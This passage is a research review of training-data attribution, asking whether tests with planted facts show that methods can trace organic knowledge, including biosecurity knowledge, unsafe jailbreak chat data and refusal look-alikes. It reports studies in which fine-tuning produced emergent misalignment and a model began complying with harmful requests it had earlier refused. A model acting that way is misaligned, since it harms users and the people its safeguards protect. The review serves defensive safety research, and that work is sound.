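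A paired test wouldn't necessarily require pretraining a model from scratch. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rerun one stretch of pretraining. The researchers choose questions that a model learned to answer between two saved checkpoints, find related documents in the text it read in between, edit those documents, and repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint. Planted documents could be inserted the same way if the developer has released the checkpoints, the optimiser's state and the data in its original order.

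Nadkarni and colleagues found documents by shared names and by text search, but neither method fully explained what the models knew. This is a problem for the organic half of a paired test, which must establish where the model learned each fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) suggests that deleting the sentences containing both of a fact's names is not enough to remove its sources. The researchers trained an English model further on Persian text and measured how many facts it could state in Persian. With those sentences deleted, the model scored 30.1% on the study's "non-transfer" measure. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, it scored 24.4%, almost the same as the original English model's 24.1%. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference.

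### Fictional documents as planted facts

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides planted facts in documents that look much more like web text than FTRACE's templates do. A language model invented 100 events and wrote about each in five styles: news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers tested models only on the questions that this language model could not answer without seeing the documents.

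Kirchenbauer and colleagues added the documents to further training of existing Llama and Gemma models, with 5% fictional and 95% ordinary web text. They measured four things:

- how well the models predicted fictional documents, both those in the training data and those held back;
- whether they could reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document word for word;
- how much probability they gave to the right answers;
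- how often they chose the right answer from a list of four.

They did not score any attribution method or pretrain a model from scratch. They also say it is unknown whether a model would learn anything from the documents if these made up 0.0005% of a trillion-token corpus instead of 5%.

One of their results is a problem for any attribution test that uses this material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two-thirds of the events and then tested it on all of them. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose almost equally on events in the training data (from 31.9% to 45.3%) and events it had never read about (from 30.5% to 43.4%).

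The model had therefore learned something general about the fictional documents that helped it choose answers. Of the 1,351 questions about trained events that it first got wrong, it later got 357 right. At the rate of improvement for unseen events, it would have gotten about 338 right, so by that estimate only around 19 of the new correct answers depended on having read about the particular event. A test that counted the event's documents as the source of all 357 answers would mark many correct traces as errors, as the labels on organic facts do.

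Some of this comes from flaws in the multiple-choice lists. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appears as an option in almost a third of the questions, and models often chose it before training. Learning to avoid it would raise accuracy on both trained and unseen events. Questions without options might separate the two groups better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggest that the fictional documents about different events may have more in common than intended.

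The form of the documents may also matter. When the researchers trained on structured outlines of the events instead of full documents, the models memorised the outlines quickly but improved least on the questions. Because the set of outlines was much smaller, the models trained on each one more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of repetition. Even so, the result is a reason to plant facts in varied prose.

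A paired test could address the guessing problem by applying Sindlinger and colleagues' selection rule to both injected and organic facts. Researchers would train two copies of a model, each on text that leaves out the sources of a different half of the facts. They would keep a fact only if the copy trained on its sources answers correctly and the other copy does not. They would repeat the training with several seeds to remove facts that pass by chance, then search the full training text for the sources of the remaining facts. The planted documents would also have to be about as frequent as the organic sources, because at 5% of the training text they would be far more common than the sources of most real facts.

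## What the gaps mean for locating hazardous knowledge

Attribution would be especially useful for knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of a model, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could find the text that taught it, delete that text and train a safer model. However, nobody appears to have measured how well any method traces dangerous knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary pretraining. The case for trying rests on an argument from planted tests:

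1. A method finds the planted documents that taught a model certain facts.
2. It will therefore also find the ordinary documents that taught a model something dangerous.
3. Deleting those documents and retraining will therefore remove the knowledge.

Researchers use planted facts as a stand-in for organic ones when a model is too large to retrain many times. Bergson, an open-source library of attribution methods, includes a set of invented facts for this purpose (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026). But the paired tests showed that a method can find planted documents and still miss organic sources. It can also find sources whose deletion barely changes the model.

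### Biosecurity text added in fine-tuning

Quirke and colleagues also report the nearest thing to a direct test on dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had pretrained for *Deep Ignorance* on text without most documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The fine-tuning data contained 130 million tokens, about 85% from a collection of scientific text that accompanies WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the rest from more general training text. Researchers use WMDP's biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because the questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but are not dangerous themselves.

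To score the tokens, Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the whole training run. It gives each training token a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treats the final parameters $\theta_T(w)$ as a function of all the weights. A token's score is the rate at which the query loss changes with its weight:

$$s_i=\left.\frac{\partial L(z_q,\theta_T(w))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

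A negative score means more weight on the token would improve the model's answers. The influence function estimates a similar derivative from the finished model alone, under assumptions that don't hold for language models. MAGIC computes the derivative for the actual training run, which requires states saved throughout training.

The extra work greatly improves accuracy. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on encyclopedia text 400 times and compared the actual changes in loss with those each method predicted. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

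In the biosecurity experiment, removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential and retraining the model raised its loss on the benchmark questions by 0.062. Removing a random 10% raised the loss by 0.003.

The fine-tuning text is organic in that it was written for other purposes, but the design is closer to a planted test than to an audit of pretraining. The researchers knew where the knowledge came from because they had just added it to a model with little earlier exposure to the subject. Most of the fine-tuning text was relevant, whereas only a small part of a pretraining corpus would be. The model was pretrained on 550 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as the search covered. Fine-tuning also took only about 1,000 steps, so it was practical to save the states that MAGIC requires.

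An outside auditor usually has only the finished model. Quirke and colleagues point out that in this case MAGIC works only for fine-tuning the auditor does themselves. They still suggest exact methods like MAGIC for filtering out biosecurity knowledge, because such filtering needs very high accuracy. Someone auditing another developer's pretraining would have to use a less accurate method such as TrackStar. Quirke and colleagues give an example of setting up TrackStar to search a public training corpus for text relevant to the same biology questions, but they report no results from it.

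The experiment also lacks a comparison with removing tokens based on their content. A list of technical terms, made without using the model, might also have picked out tokens that matter more than random ones.

### What a rise in loss means for capability

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a rise of 0.062 multiplies the probability of the right answer by $e^{-0.062}$, or about 0.94. If the right option had a probability of 40% before the removal, it would have about 37.6% afterwards. If the next-best option had 30%, the model would still choose correctly. Loss can rise in this way on every question without changing the benchmark score.

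The result is good evidence that MAGIC found tokens that mattered more than average, but not that removing them removed the knowledge. Whether it did depends on how much the model had learned from fine-tuning, and Quirke and colleagues don't report the loss before fine-tuning. The removal undid more than three-quarters of the learning if fine-tuning had lowered the loss by 0.08, but less than a tenth if it had lowered the loss by 0.8. A small gain from fine-tuning is plausible, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning the subject through 300 million tokens of similar text.

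Some of the change may also have little to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Quirke and colleagues used a subset of 868 questions, excluding those that three other models could answer from the options alone, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores on questions about biological threats often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. Some of MAGIC's most influential tokens may have helped in the same way. A second benchmark on unrelated subjects would have shown whether the removal damaged question answering in general.

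Even a large drop in the WMDP score would only be evidence about factual knowledge. Carrying out a dangerous project may need other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools, which WMDP does not test.

### Unsafe examples among harmless look-alikes

The argument also assumes that methods reliably find planted documents, but whether they do depends heavily on the other text around those documents. In one DATE-LM task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe chat examples into 10,000 ordinary chats and used the mixture to fine-tune the three models from their factual test. They then took 10 or 30 other examples from the same unsafe source as queries and ranked the training examples by their average score over those queries.

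They measured the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe examples that are flagged. Both change down the ranking, and the area under the curve is roughly the average precision at the ranks where unsafe examples appear. If the only two unsafe examples are at ranks 1 and 4, it is about (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.007 on this task because so few examples are unsafe.

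In a harder version, Jiao and colleagues added between 66 and 121 look-alikes, in which the assistant refuses similar harmful requests. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer. The table shows scores on Pythia-1B for two of the three unsafe sources. JailbreakBench is a highly structured set of harmful requests, while ToxicChat contains real conversations between users and AI models. WildGuard is a language model that other researchers trained to recognise unsafe text, and it does not use the model under investigation.

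| Method | JailbreakBench, ordinary chats | JailbreakBench, look-alikes added | ToxicChat, ordinary chats | ToxicChat, look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.999 | 0.396 | 0.084 | 0.194 |
| Grad-Sim | 1.000 | 0.434 | 0.106 | 0.362 |
| LESS | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.388 | 0.326 |
| DataInf | 0.999 | 0.396 | 0.204 | 0.195 |
| EK-FAC | 1.000 | 0.373 | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| Representation similarity | 0.986 | 0.578 | 0.374 | 0.335 |
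| WildGuard | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.560 | 0.551 |

On JailbreakBench, Grad-Dot falls from 0.999 to 0.396. The 70 unsafe examples and 100 look-alikes all contain harmful requests. A method that ranked these 170 examples above the ordinary chats, but in random order, would score about 0.43. Grad-Dot's score is thus roughly what one would expect if it detected harmful requests but did not distinguish compliance from refusal. A refusal ought to make the model less likely to comply, so a method that tracked influence should rank refusals near the bottom.

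The collapse is mostly limited to JailbreakBench. On the two smaller models, no gradient method lost more than 0.18 on either of the other sources, and some scores rose. But scores on those sources were lower to begin with. Even without look-alikes, the gradient methods scored between 0.08 and 0.39 on ToxicChat with Pythia-1B. ToxicChat examples are harder to recognise by any method, since WildGuard also does much worse on them, but its score falls by only 0.43 from JailbreakBench to ToxicChat, while the gradient methods' scores fall by 0.61 to 0.92. Researchers injected both sets of examples, so these drops don't measure an accuracy gap between injected and organic text, but they do show how much the score on an injected set can depend on how uniform that set is.

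These scores also depend on the query. Jiao and colleagues used prompts with responses from the same unsafe source as queries. When they used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, every gradient method scored 0.007 or less on JailbreakBench, no better than chance. They attribute the low scores to noise in the gradients. An auditor investigating a worrying answer would normally start from the model's own response and have no known bad examples to match.

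Earlier work had reported better results with injected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared training examples with a small set of known unsafe ones. A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, traces part of the difficulty to neutral words. A few words make an example unsafe, while many others only make it fluent and dilute its score. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in documents about planted facts. The later version's method removes some of this noise from both the queries and the training examples. It outperformed the leading existing methods, most of which rely on moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias.

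Discarding neutral words may not solve the problem of look-alikes, because an answered request and a refused one can share the words that make the request harmful. Biology text has many such look-alikes, including safety guidance, public-health reports and textbooks.

### Whether removal matters more than detection

AUPRC counts only examples from the unsafe source as correct, but a developer may not care where an example came from, as long as deleting it makes the model safer. Jiao and colleagues tested this without look-alikes by removing the 30 examples that a method ranked highest and retraining the model. GPT-4o then scored the new model's responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored 5.

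| Model and unsafe source | All data | No unsafe examples | LESS's top 30 removed | WildGuard's top 30 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest-response | 74.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 33.3 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 17.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest-response | 68.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 66.0 |
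| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest-response | 86.0 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 |

LESS beats WildGuard in all nine rows, even though WildGuard had the better average AUPRC on every model. Averaged over the rows, removing the examples LESS chose lowers the rate from 49.6% to 40.7%, close to the 40.1% for models that never saw an unsafe example. Removing WildGuard's choices lowers it only to 48.9%. This fits the retraining results on organic facts, where documents with poor retrieval scores also had more effect than those BM25 chose.

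The individual figures are noisy, however. They are consistent with tests of only 10 prompts for XSTest-response and 30 for the other sources, each answered five times. On Pythia-1B with JailbreakBench, LESS ranked the unsafe examples perfectly, so all 30 deleted examples must have been unsafe, yet the rate of harmful responses rose from 38.7% to 42.0%. In four rows, deleting the 30 examples LESS selected appears to work better than never adding any unsafe ones. Either some ordinary chats also encouraged harmful answers or the difference is due to chance. Jiao and colleagues don't report results for deleting random examples, which could help decide between these explanations.

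They also report no retraining with look-alikes present, the case that matters more for safety. If a method flags refusals as unsafe, deleting what it flags could remove the examples that taught the model to refuse.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* makes almost exactly the comparison this argument needs, though for behaviours rather than facts. They first tested several methods on a planted behaviour, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

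| Method | Share of the planted examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random deletion | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from the model's activations. The judge reads and rates each training example without using the trained model. On this test, both removed the behaviour completely or almost completely.

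Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to seven behaviours that arose when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a sample of its developers' own data. The behaviours included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples rarely had more effect than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", but deleting the top-ranked 10% did not reduce how often the model said "your feelings are valid". Even removing every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the model's use of bold.

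Refusing harmful requests was the exception, because deleting examples chosen by the probe or the judge did reduce refusals. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already in the model before this stage, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. This is another case of the prior knowledge problem, one that even an accurate ranking of the fine-tuning data could not fix.

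The two halves of the study are not perfectly matched. The planted advice made up half of its training set, and each method deleted half of the data. The organic tests deleted at most a quarter and used a small training run. Still, the methods that removed a planted behaviour mostly failed on organic ones.

Attribution methods can sometimes trace organic behaviours. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes how Olmo 2 7B, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, began complying with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Removing the data that a probe flagged reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than the gradient-based methods did. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same pairs reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of those labels were the wrong way round. The case resembled a planted one in the ways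 that matter for tracing, because the model had learned something new at a known stage of training from a limited set of faulty examples.

### Filtering by content

A developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge may not need attribution. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text by its content before pretraining, so they did not have to trace each fact a model learned to the document it came from.

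O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents in the WMDP collection. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining text, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough listed terms. This deleted 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in a final stage of training. Quirke and colleagues later fine-tuned the model trained on the remaining text.

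The filtered models scored at about chance on biology questions when they could not compare the possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also stayed weak on the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text. This is direct evidence that deleting organic text can keep a model from learning a body of knowledge. The filtering worked by removing nearly everything on the subject, including harmless documents, whereas attribution is meant to find the few that matter. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted only the sentences they found stating each fact, their model still learned 60% of the facts.

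Content filters require someone to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and Pan and colleagues criticise moderation classifiers for depending on fixed categories of this kind. A filter will also miss a document that teaches something dangerous without using the expected terms. Attribution could in principle find such a document by starting from what the model has learned. Even complete deletion has limits, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

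The same models could support a better test of attribution, because O'Brien and colleagues released versions trained with and without the filtered text. Researchers could pick questions that only the unfiltered model answers correctly, trace its answers to training documents, and count how many of the top-ranked documents come from the text that the filter removed. With a random ranking, about 8% would. The labels would be coarse, but the model would have learned the facts organically in pretraining, and they would be close to the kind of knowledge that auditors care about.

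### How much a planted test should count

Tests with planted facts are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. Planted documents usually state the fact plainly, the labels are reliable, and the model has no earlier knowledge of the fact to confuse the result. A method that fails under these conditions will probably fail on ordinary text too, but one that passes may only have matched answers, names or a common format.

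Failing a planted test tells us more than passing one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 30% of candidate methods can trace organic knowledge, that these pass a planted test 95% of the time, and that the others pass 70% of the time. The chance that a method works on organic knowledge then rises from 30% to 37% if it passes and falls to 7% if it fails. The result depends most on how often methods that can't trace organic knowledge still pass. That rate may well be high, since all five gradient methods scored at least 0.999 on JailbreakBench before Jiao and colleagues added look-alikes to Pythia-1B's training data. Harder planted tests would lower it and make a pass more informative.

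A method's failure can also mislead when the planted text causes it. Grad-Dot found almost none of the documents about invented functions until Yu and colleagues changed the loss, and then it found nearly all of them. A failure should therefore count against the method only for the setup and text tested, and the cause is worth investigating before abandoning the method.

Auditors face a similar asymmetry when they search for dangerous text, because they can read and judge a hit, but an empty search may only mean that the method missed the source. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining search, TrackStar's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 51.5% of facts. An auditor might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a corpus states a particular dangerous fact. If TrackStar missed such passages as often as it did in that search and never returned a false hit, an empty search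 would lower that chance only to 33%. An empty search with BM25, which succeeded for 84.5% of facts, would lower it to 13% under the same assumptions.

Both figures are probably too optimistic for dangerous knowledge, which a model may infer from many documents that are harmless on their own. Even a perfect search for a passage stating the fact would then return nothing, although the model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues showed what their filtered models lacked by questioning them directly and then trying to teach them the missing material, rather than by relying on a search.
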